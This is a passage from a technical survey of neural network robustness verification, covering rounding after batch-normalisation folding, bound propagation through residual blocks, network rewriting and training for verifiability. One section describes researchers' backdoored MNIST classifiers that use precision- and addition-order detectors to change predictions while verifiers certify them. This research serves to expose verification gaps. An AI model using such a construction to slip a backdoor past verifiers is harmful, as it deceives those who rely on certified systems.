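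Each of these properties needs its own proof, and a standard robustness proof for the evaluation-mode network does not in general establish any of them. Ordinary verifiers can handle one version, in which the engineer draws 20 random patterns once and reuses them for every input. The averaged output is then deterministic, and a verifier can treat the 20 copies as one larger network.

### Rounding after folding

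Folding is mathematically exact, but computers round after almost every operation. An unfolded network rounds after the linear layer and again during normalisation, while in a folded network the new weights are rounded once, before they are used. The outputs of the two networks will often differ in the last few digits.

The order of additions also matters, because floating-point addition is not associative and $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They also note that an ONNX file leaves out many details of how the network will run. Some inference programs fold batch normalisation when they load a network, so the calculation they run may not match the file that the verifier read. *TAO* (2025) lists kernel fusion, the merging of operations, among the reasons deployed networks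 give varying outputs.

Because of these differences, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier years. They therefore published two sets of results, one accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine and one allowing a tolerance of one millionth. In the regular track, 62 answers were counted as incorrect or missing a counterexample under the exact rule, and 495 with the tolerance. Most came from SobolBox, which does not guarantee its proofs, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

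Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The organisers check every counterexample with the same version of the same inference program, and the input must lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers do not use its answer to penalise another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, although a borderline counterexample may still fail on other hardware.

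### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

A proof can fail in deployment for the same reason. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. The paper argues that existing verifiers offer only theoretical soundness, and it presents networks built to demonstrate the difference.

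Their method uses neurons that detect the precision and order in which a computer adds numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0. In 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. Another detector adds 512 ones and a very large number, then subtracts the large number. The result is 512 if the computer adds the ones first, but 0 if it starts with the large number, because rounding removes each 1 as the computer adds it. The team connected such detectors to a backdoor that changes the network's predictions.

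They inserted the backdoors into a convolutional MNIST classifier, producing two networks that react to numerical precision and three that react to the order of addition. Each network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when its backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. They tested the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, CPUs or GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. The most easily triggered backdoor was active in five of the eight. With PyTorch on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

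The team then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A configuration passed if it certified no images on a backdoored network. All ten passed on the most easily triggered order backdoor, and four passed on a harder one. None passed on the hardest order backdoor or on the precision backdoor. Running a verifier in higher precision does not solve the problem, because it makes the answer more accurate only for the theoretical network.

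An attacker designed these networks, so their failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds of network with a certifier that calculates an upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. A search through ordinary digital images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

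Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers caused rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search found counterexamples to 7.9% of the certificates.

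Batch normalisation also subtracts a constant, the stored mean, and folding moves that subtraction into the bias without removing it. A network with very large stored means could therefore lose accuracy in a similar way even without an attacker. Murray did not test this, but the means are easy to inspect.

Some verification methods account for rounding, but they have limits. Murray's own certifier accounts for the network's rounding errors and rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, but the implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Manino and colleagues tested general software verifiers, which analyse the program code that runs a network. Twelve of their 912 test programs cover batch normalisation, with layers of only 2 to 10 values. Across all 912 programs, the eight tools returned correct results for an average of 11% and wrong results for 3%, and they could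 not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could be practically sound if the deployed network always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. In its February slides, Continental (2026), the car parts company that collaborated on their research, listed an algorithm for handling changes in the order of addition as upcoming work.

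For an ordinary network, the simplest precaution is to fold batch normalisation once, verify the folded network and deploy that same file with fixed software and settings. The engineer can also set the verifier to prove a margin of, for example, 0.01 instead of zero. Rounding would then have to shift the difference between two scores by more than 0.01 to change the prediction.

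## Computing bounds through skip connections

Unlike dropout and most batch normalisation layers, a skip connection normally stays in the network that a verifier receives. The addition it performs is linear, so the verifier has no extra nonlinearity to bound. Computing bounds is still harder because they reach the addition along two paths.

In a plain network, each layer takes its input only from the layer before it, so a verifier can pass bounds from one layer to the next. In a residual block, the input $x$ goes through the layers of the branch $F$ and is also added directly to the branch's output, so the network is a graph whose paths split and meet again. Where the paths meet, the verifier has to combine the bounds on $x$ and $F(x)$. Both quantities depend on the same $x$, and the combined bounds can be very loose if the verifier ignores this.

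### A block with one ReLU

Take a block whose branch is $F(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so that

$$y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

If $x$ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is positive, the two terms cancel and $y = 0$. The true range of $y$ is therefore [−1, 0].

Interval bound propagation puts $x$ in [−1, 1] and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in [0, 1]. The smallest value it allows for $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is −1 − 1 = −2 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the computed range is [−2, 1], three times as wide as the true range of [−1, 0]. To reach the upper end, $x$ would have to be 1 on the skip path and at most 0 in the branch.

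Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds when the skip path and the branch rise and fall together. For $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [-1, 1]$, it gives the exact range, [−1, 2]. The bounds are too wide when the branch partly cancels the skip path.

A linear relaxation keeps $x$ as a variable. On this range, the upper line for the ReLU is $0.5x + 0.5$, and the lower line is $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Substituting both into $y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gives

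$$0.5x - 0.5 \ \le\ y\ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,x.$$

The left side is lowest at $x = -1$, where it equals the true minimum of −1. The right side is highest at $x = 1$, where it equals $1-\alpha$. A slope of $\alpha = 1$ therefore gives an upper bound of 0, which makes the computed range exact, while $\alpha = 0$ gives an upper bound of 1, which is no better than the interval result.

### Propagating bounds through a graph

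Researchers first derived such bounds by hand. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) extended linear relaxation from feed-forward networks to networks with arbitrary skip connections, and *CNN-Cert* (2018) derived formulas for residual blocks. Each new architecture needed its own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this work in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) with a library called auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds from a network's graph much as machine learning libraries compute gradients. α,β-CROWN uses this library to compute its bounds.

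In its backward mode, auto_LiRPA starts with the output and repeatedly replaces each value with linear bounds in terms of that value's inputs. For the upper bound on $y$, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The output $y$ starts with a coefficient of 1.
2. The addition passes this coefficient to both the skip path and the branch.
3. In the branch, the minus sign gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ a coefficient of −1. An upper bound on $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ needs the lower line, so the branch contributes $-\alpha$ to the coefficient of $x$.
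4. The library adds the contributions from the two paths, which gives $1-\alpha$.
5. It then uses the range of $x$ to turn the expression into a number.

The addition in step 4 has to come before step 5. If a verifier used the range of $x$ on each path separately, the skip path would contribute 1 and the branch $\alpha$, giving an upper bound of $1+\alpha$, which is never better than the interval bound.

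In a larger graph, auto_LiRPA counts, for each value, how many of the operations that use it are still to be processed. It moves back past a value only when that count reaches zero, so that all the coefficients have arrived. Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that the resulting bounds are sound on any graph without cycles if the rule for each operation is sound.

### Choosing the slope

CROWN, the method that auto_LiRPA generalises, gives the lower line a slope of 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and a slope of 0 otherwise. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepPoly, a closely related method, uses a slope of 1 when the range extends equally far in both directions. The example's range, [−1, 1], does so, and CROWN therefore gives an upper bound of 1 while DeepPoly gives 0. If $x$ ranges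 from −2 to 1, both methods use a slope of 0 and give an upper bound of 1, although $y$ still never exceeds 0.

No single slope α for the linear lower bound on ReLU suits every block. For $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on [−1, 1], the resulting lower bound on $y$ is $-1-\alpha$. A slope of 0 gives the exact minimum of −1, while a slope of 1 gives −2, which is worse than interval arithmetic.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead adjust the slopes by gradient steps, the way training adjusts weights. In the example, the upper bound $1-\alpha$ falls as the slope $\alpha$ rises, so the steps raise $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the exact range. This method is the α-CROWN part of α,β-CROWN.

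If the input ranges of the ReLUs are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming over the triangle relaxation. Optimising the slopes can also tighten the ranges computed for hidden neurons, so the final bound can be better than the linear program's. The resulting verifier was about 30 times as fast as a basic branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programming, partly because it ran computations in parallel on a graphics card.

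A tighter bound on one block also helps in the next layer. Suppose $y$ feeds another ReLU neuron. The optimised range [−1, 0] shows that this neuron always outputs zero. With the interval range [−2, 1], or the range [−1, 1] from slope 0, the neuron counts as unstable and the verifier may have to split on it. The number of unstable neurons in a residual network therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

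### Memory and time

Adding the coefficients where paths meet takes little computation. The running time depends mostly on how many neurons need bounds. If running the network once takes time $r$, backward propagation takes about $Kr$ to bound $K$ class scores. But relaxing each ReLU requires a range for its input, and computing all those ranges by the same method takes about $Nr$ for $N$ neurons, where $N$ can be hundreds of thousands.

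A verifier can save time by using intervals for the hidden neurons and backward propagation only for the class scores. In a residual network, however, the intervals treat the two branches at each internal addition as independent, although both depend on the same input, and this can loosen the bounds.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 values has 16,384 neurons. Expressing bounds for all of them in terms of another layer of the same size takes about 268 million coefficients, or 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, and the lower and upper bounds each need a set this size. While the verifier works back through a residual branch, it also has to store the coefficients from the skip path.

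*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reduces the memory needed by leaving out coefficients that must be zero. Its verifier, GPUPoly, works back through the two paths of a residual block separately and adds the coefficients at the block's input. Through two 3 × 3 convolutions, one neuron depends on a 5 × 5 window of that input, while through the skip path it depends on a single position, so GPUPoly has to align the two sets of coefficients before adding them. GPUPoly handled a 34-layer ResNet with 967,000 neurons on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. An existing GPU implementation of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of the paper's 16 networks.

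Zhong, Ta and colleagues report that DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer ResNet, running on an ordinary processor. Their tool, BBPoly, took less than about an hour per image on networks of this kind. It summarises each residual block with linear bounds on its output in terms of its input, so later calculations can skip the block. This loses some precision, widening one neuron's range from [1, 5.5] to [1, 6] in a small example from the paper.

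Running times can vary enormously between networks with the same architecture, depending on how they were trained. GPUPoly's median time on an 18-layer ResNet was 397 seconds after adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. After certified training, the median was 0.017 seconds, even though the radius was about 16 times as large. GPUPoly stops refining a neuron's bounds once they prove that the neuron is stable, and certified training leaves few unstable neurons. A published time for "a ResNet18" is therefore of little use without details of its training.

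The time and memory needed for certified training also depend on the architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to train networks on CIFAR-10. Certified training took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training for a seven-layer convolutional network, and 3.8 to 4.1 times as long for a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt. It used 2.3 times as much memory for the convolutional network and 3.1 to 4.2 times as much for the others. The networks also differ in size and depth, so skip connections may not be the reason for the larger increases.

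### Rewriting a residual network as a plain one

Another approach is to remove the skip connections before verification. The example block computes the same function as $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has no skip connection and for which intervals give the exact range. Most blocks have no such convenient form, but Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, present a general method called REDNet. It sends the skipped value through the ReLU layer in an extra neuron. Since a ReLU would erase negative values, REDNet first adds a constant that keeps the value non-negative and subtracts it afterwards. In the example, $x$ is never below −1, so a constant of 1 is enough:

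$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1.$$

The extra neuron is always active, so branch and bound does not need to split on it. The rewriting alone does not tighten the bounds. The interval bounds are still [−2, 1], and the linear upper bound is still $1-\alpha$.

The two forms agree only when $x$ is at least −1. At $x = -3$, the original block outputs −3 and the rewritten one outputs −1. REDNet therefore has to build a new network for each input set, and a proof about that network applies to the original only on that set.

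Carrying values through every ReLU layer makes the layers wider, but REDNet then shrinks the network by removing stable neurons. It deletes neurons that always output zero. Neurons that are always active behave linearly, so REDNet can merge those in each layer into one neuron per neuron in the next layer. It starts from the last hidden layer, which feeds an output layer with only one neuron per class. The reduced network computes the same function on the input set, apart from rounding, whereas some other methods replace the network with a simpler approximation.

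The team tested REDNet on 12 networks, six of them residual, after removing properties known to be false. The table shows the results for α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, with a 300-second time limit. The speedups cover only properties that the verifier settled both before and after rewriting.

| Residual network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after (average) | Proofs before | Proofs after | Speedup |
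|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST SkipNet | 71,650 | 7,019 | 26 of 31 | 29 of 31 | 1.7× |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet4b | 14,436 | 7,607 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 1.3× |
| CIFAR-10 ResNetA | 11,364 | 4,655 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 1.3× |
| CIFAR-10 ResNetB | 11,364 | 4,426 | 28 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 1.4× |
| CIFAR-100 medium | 55,460 | 2,395 | 20 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2.5× |
| CIFAR-100 large | 286,820 | 7,207 | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 2.5× |

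α,β-CROWN already supports skip connections, so it gained from the smaller networks and not from better compatibility. The average speedup was 1.8 for the six residual networks and 1.3 for the other six. Without the two CIFAR-100 networks, which lost the largest share of their neurons, the residual average is 1.4.

Rewriting made a bigger difference for PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that considers several ReLUs together. Before rewriting, PRIMA crashed on the MNIST SkipNet and timed out on all 48 CIFAR-100 properties, with a limit of 2,000 seconds each. After rewriting, it proved one SkipNet property and 21 of the CIFAR-100 properties. Rewriting made PRIMA 1.99 times as fast on average across the networks.

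For the verifier VeriNet, the average speedup was 1.65, and the number of proofs rose from 81 to 102. But 18 of the 21 additional proofs came from two convolutional networks that VeriNet could not read before, so they are not evidence about skip connections. The team also tried one property per network on Venus, Debona, nnenum and PeregriNN, and reports that rewriting let tools with limited support accept more networks. Venus still rejected the SkipNet because that network ends with a ReLU.

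REDNet handles only operations that it can express with linear layers and ReLUs. It cannot multiply two computed values, which rules out the attention operation in transformers. It also turns convolutions into fully connected layers, which can make them slower to process. A 3 × 3 convolution between two layers of 16 channels has 2,304 weights, but the equivalent fully connected layer on 32 × 32 inputs has a matrix with 268 million entries, most of them zero.

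The largest network in the tests had 286,820 ReLUs. REDNet could reduce it with CROWN bounds but ran out of memory with α-CROWN bounds. The method also depends on finding many stable neurons. ResNet4b, which had no robust training, lost only about half its neurons, while the large CIFAR-100 network, trained with both adversarial and certified methods, lost 97%. The reduction for an ordinarily trained ResNet is likely to be closer to ResNet4b's.

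### Current support for residual networks

Most leading tools no longer need such rewriting. Kaulen and colleagues record that in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark, and CORA entered both ResNet benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. nnenum entered neither of these, but it did enter LinearizeNN, which has a single added skip connection.

Published descriptions of what a verification tool supports can conflict. In *ModelVerification.jl*, Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) write that NNV 2.0 does not support ResNets, but they list it in their comparison table as supporting general computation graphs. NNV entered the whole regular track in 2025, including four benchmarks labelled as residual. An engineer can check support by running the tool on the exported network.

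New verification methods often still begin with plain networks. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a verifier for fully connected ReLU networks and leaves residual connections as an extension, because supporting them would require merging bounds from several branches. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) outlines how its optimisation problem could include an identity skip connection but does not test this experimentally.

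### Separating skip connections from depth

Residual networks are often deep, so a loose bound could come from the depth, the skip connections or both. Repeating the example block leaves the true output range at [−1, 0], but the interval bounds widen from [−2, 1] after one block to [−3, 1] after two and [−11, 1] after ten. Depth alone does not explain this, because interval bounds stay exact through ten layers of the equivalent form $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They also stay exact through any number of residual blocks of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the effect of a skip connection on interval bounds depends on the weights.

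Certifiers based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change, have a similar problem. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives the usual bound for the whole block, $1+L$, where $L$ is the branch's constant. This gives 2 for the example block, whose true constant is 1. Over ten blocks, the bound grows to 1,024 while the true constant is still 1.

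*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) avoids the loose estimate by making the branch linear and placing the nonlinearity after the addition. The block is then equivalent to a single convolution, but the skip connection still helps during training. The method requires training a new network, so it can't be applied to an existing ResNet.

Experiments often change depth and skip connections together. Wei and colleagues verified two CIFAR-10 networks on 100 images with a black square placed over part of each. Verification took 94 seconds for ResNet2b, which has two residual blocks, and 1,086 seconds for ResNet4b, which has four blocks but only 10% more parameters. Each added block brought both a skip connection and more layers. The property being verified also held for more images on ResNet4b, and the team links this to the longer time.

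*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) varied the depth of convolutional networks from 3 to 13 layers. After certified training, interval bounds loosened rapidly with depth up to seven layers and then tightened again. Depth alone can therefore change how tight the bounds are.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) compared graph neural networks with and without skip connections at depths of one, two and four layers. The networks with skip connections had certified robustness at least as good as those without, and certified robustness generally fell as depth increased. The certificates cover changes to training labels, not inputs, so the result may not extend to bound propagation through an image classifier.

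## Measuring how training changes the difficulty of proof

GPUPoly's running times on 18-layer ResNets differed enormously because the networks were trained differently. Batch normalisation and dropout also affect the trained weights, even if an engineer removes both layers before verification. How far a result for a plain network carries over therefore depends partly on how each component affects the weights.

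### Weight sizes, zeros and unstable neurons

A neuron might add two weighted inputs, each between −1 and 1, to a constant of 1.5. If both weights are 1, its value ranges from −0.5 to 3.5 and the neuron is unstable. If both are 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2.5 and the neuron is stable. The width of the range is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so smaller weights also pass narrower ranges to the next layer. Weights of exactly zero also help verifiers that use linear programming, because the solver has fewer variables to handle.

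*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that each unstable neuron can double the number of cases an exact verifier must check. Ten fewer unstable neurons therefore cut the maximum number of cases by a factor of 1,024.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every continuous piecewise linear function that has one input and never decreases, some ReLU network computes it with exact interval bounds. The residual block $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the previous section computes such a function, but its interval bounds are loose. They become exact when the same function is written as $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

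No finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has a triangle relaxation that is exact on every input box. This has been proved even for networks with arbitrary skip connections. Training can therefore tighten bounds, but for some functions it can't make them exact on every box.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They used plain convolutional networks, adversarial training and an exact verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. The table shows their results on MNIST at radius 0.1 as they added one measure after another.

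| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Adding a penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Also setting tiny weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Also removing rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first network and 120 seconds per image for the others. The team tried only 100 images on the first network because verification was so slow. The architecture hardly changed from row to row, and accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point, but the average solve time fell by a factor of about 460.

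The team then added a penalty for unstable neurons. For a neuron whose value lies between $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. For the range [−1, 2], the product is −2 and the penalty is 0.76. Training lowers the total penalty, which pushes ranges away from zero.

With the penalty, verification on MNIST was 4 to 13 times as fast, and test accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points. A heavier penalty left only 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times as fast, but accuracy fell by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times.

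These speedups count only solving time. The verifier also spent 4 to 10 seconds per MNIST image building the problem. The 13-fold figure comes from radius 0.1, where the average solving time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds. If building took equally long for both networks, the total time fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3.

A network can also become easier to verify without becoming more robust. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, because the verifier finished more often within 120 seconds. Meanwhile, test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the share of images that withstood a strong attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

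Increasing a network's size can make proof harder. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a larger network trained with the same penalty withstood the attack on 93.25% of images, against 92.05% for the smaller one. But the verifier proved robustness for 59.60% of images on the larger network, compared with 80.68% on the smaller one.

Xiao and colleagues expected their method to help any exact verifier, but they tested it with only one. Later work has the same aim. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a training method that rewards consistent neuron states across nearby inputs.

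### What a count of unstable neurons measures

Researchers usually report unstable neurons as a share. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, define it for $m$ neurons and $n$ inputs as

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{\,l_j(x_i)\le 0\le u_j(x_i)\,\},$$

where $l_j(x_i)$ and $u_j(x_i)$ are the computed bounds on neuron $j$ around input $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if zero lies between them. The share can mislead when networks differ in size. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 are unstable is probably easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable.

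The count of unstable neurons also depends on the bounding method. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, ordinary interval arithmetic overestimated the count by up to 128.5%. An improved version, which cancels terms that pass through always-active neurons, cut that to 36.8%. Its error in the first two layers was below 0.4%. Two published counts are therefore comparable only if they use the same bounding method and the same radius.

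Sampling gives a lower limit on the number of unstable neurons. For *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training published at ICML 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran each network on 50 random perturbations of every image and counted the neurons that changed state. Every neuron counted this way is unstable, but sampling can miss others. For networks with certified training, the sampled count came very close to the upper limit from interval bounds, so both must be nearly right. The gap may be much wider for an ordinarily trained network.

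By this measure, networks trained on MNIST had far fewer unstable neurons after adversarial or certified training than after ordinary training. At radius 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

### How normalisation can make a neuron unstable

In the folding example, batch normalisation made a neuron unstable for inputs from 0 to 2 by changing the range of values entering its ReLU from [1, 5] to [−1, 2].

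The neuron would instead be stable if training had learned a shift of 2.5 rather than 0.5, because the range would be [1, 4]. Over the training data, normalisation sets the mean of the ReLU's input to the learned shift $\beta$ and its standard deviation to the learned scale $\gamma$.

Suppose that a neuron's normalised value follows a bell curve over the images, with $\gamma = 1$, and that a perturbation can move it by up to 0.1 in either direction. The neuron is then unstable on every image for which its value is within 0.1 of zero, which is about 8% of images if $\beta = 0$ and about 1% if $\beta = -2$. If perturbations can move the value by up to 1, the figure for $\beta = 0$ rises to 68%. The effect of batch normalisation on stability therefore depends on where training sets the shift and on how much perturbations grow before they reach the neuron.

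### Batch normalisation in certified training

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), by Shi, Wang and colleagues, reports the most detailed experiment on batch normalisation and provability. They wanted to shorten IBP training, which usually begins with a warm-up that slowly raises the radius from zero. Some earlier schedules ran for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data).

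One reason for the long warm-up is that intervals explode in an untrained network. If a layer's neurons each have $n$ inputs, and the weights are random and symmetric around zero, the average interval width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

The factor of one half appears because a ReLU halves the average width. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing starting weights, the growth factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$.

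CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most certified training research uses, has layers with 576, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs per neuron, which give growth factors of 6.0, 8.5 and 45. The average width grows about 117,000 times from the output of the first convolution to the hidden fully connected layer. The team instead drew starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the growth factor exactly 1.

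This calculation leaves out batch normalisation, which divides a neuron's values by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is below 1, the division widens the interval again and can partly undo the benefit of the new starting weights.

The other difficulty is that IBP training switches neurons off. An always-inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width, and training can tighten the bounds by making more neurons inactive. But a network with few working neurons classifies poorly. Shi and colleagues tested how the two steps of batch normalisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) affect the number of inactive neurons in CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The unstable share in the table is 100% minus the shares of the other two states.

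| Normalisation | Always active | Always inactive | Unstable | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
| Subtracting the mean | 13.5% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| Dividing by the deviation | 16.9% | 80.4% | 2.7% | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 51.7% | 65.6% |

Full normalisation left nearly three times as many neurons always active and slightly more neurons unstable, but verified error was lower. Ranking the networks by unstable neurons alone would therefore have wrongly placed the first network above the fully normalised one.

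A separate test compared networks with normalisation in different places, leaving out the team's new starting weights and extra penalties. Each verified error is an average over five training runs.

| Batch normalisation | Verified error, 70 epochs | Standard error, 160 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| After convolutions only | 71.12% | 57.21% | 69.21% |
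| After every hidden layer | 69.88% | 53.80% | 67.01% |

Over 160 epochs, normalising every hidden layer lowered verified error by 2.4 percentage points. Normalising only the convolutions lowered it by 0.2, which is less than the variation between runs, and over 70 epochs it was worse than no normalisation. The full version differs from the partial one only in having a normalisation layer after the hidden fully connected layer, so a label such as "with batch normalisation" omits a detail that can change the result.

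The gain came from better classification, as the share of correctly classified images that interval bounds could prove robust hardly changed. Without normalisation, the 160-epoch network classified 42.92% of images correctly and interval bounds proved 30.57% robust, which is 71% of the correct ones. With full normalisation, the figures were 46.20% and 32.99%, again 71%.

The effect also varies with the training method. CROWN-IBP uses linear relaxation during the warm-up, often with a shortcut called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding every class score. Adding batch normalisation lowered its verified error from 68.02% to 66.93% without loss fusion, and from 76.11% to 68.8% with it.

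Some training improvements may depend on normalisation and so carry over badly to networks without it. On fully normalised networks, the team's new starting weights and penalties lowered verified error from 67.01% to 65.58%. The last row of the table of neuron states has the same 65.58%, so the other rows presumably include these additions too. If so, they did not help the network without normalisation, whose verified error was 69.91% with them and 69.43% without.

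Mao and colleagues found faults in how earlier certified training code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split each batch to save memory and then normalised each part with its own statistics. Others changed the statistics between two calculations in the same training step, so the two parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks. These faults may have affected earlier comparisons of training methods.

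### A stability penalty on normalised networks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested more directly whether a method for plain networks carries over. They applied the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues to a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, which they also pruned by removing its least important weights. After certified training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the verifier proved 50.1% of images robust with pruning alone and 46.3% with both. The penalty also lowered this percentage on the other two datasets, by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

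The team traces the problem to the normalisation scale. The penalty acts on the range after normalisation, so training can lower the penalty by changing the scale. Halving both the scale and the shift, for example, turns the range [−1, 2] into [−0.5, 1] and cuts the penalty from 0.76 to −0.46, but the neuron is as unstable as before.

Their remedy divides $l\,u$ by $\gamma^2$ to cancel the scale, and also stops the penalty from changing $\gamma$ during training. With this version, the verifier proved 51.2% of images robust. The network trained with the original penalty had lower measured instability but, again, fewer proofs. The comparison used only 200 test images and did not include a version without normalisation, because pruned networks did not train reliably without it. The idea of reducing instability still carried over to networks with normalisation, but only after one change to the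 formula.

### Do rankings of training methods carry over to residual networks?

Shi and colleagues compared three training methods on CNN-7 and on two networks with skip connections, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt. All three networks had full batch normalisation, so the comparison cannot show what happens without it.

On CIFAR-10 over 160 epochs, the three training methods ranked in the same order on every network. The team's own method had the lowest verified error, with 65.58% on CNN-7, 65.91% on the Wide-ResNet and 66.91% on the ResNeXt. Standard IBP came second with 67.01%, 67.45% and 68.28%, and CROWN-IBP third with 69.67%, 70.07% and 71.26%. The best and worst methods differed by 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

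On TinyImageNet, the team's method still came first, but second place changed. The table gives verified error for two warm-up lengths, with the second-placed result in italics.

| Warm-up | Network | Shi and colleagues' method | Standard IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | CNN-7 | 82.45% | 82.92% | *82.81%* |
| 10 epochs | Wide-ResNet | 82.49% | *83.00%* | 83.65% |
| 10 epochs | ResNeXt | 85.77% | *87.15%* | 89.11% |
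| 20 epochs | CNN-7 | 82.36% | *82.84%* | 83.35% |
| 20 epochs | Wide-ResNet | 82.75% | 83.17% | *83.08%* |
| 20 epochs | ResNeXt | 85.78% | 87.10% | *86.43%* |

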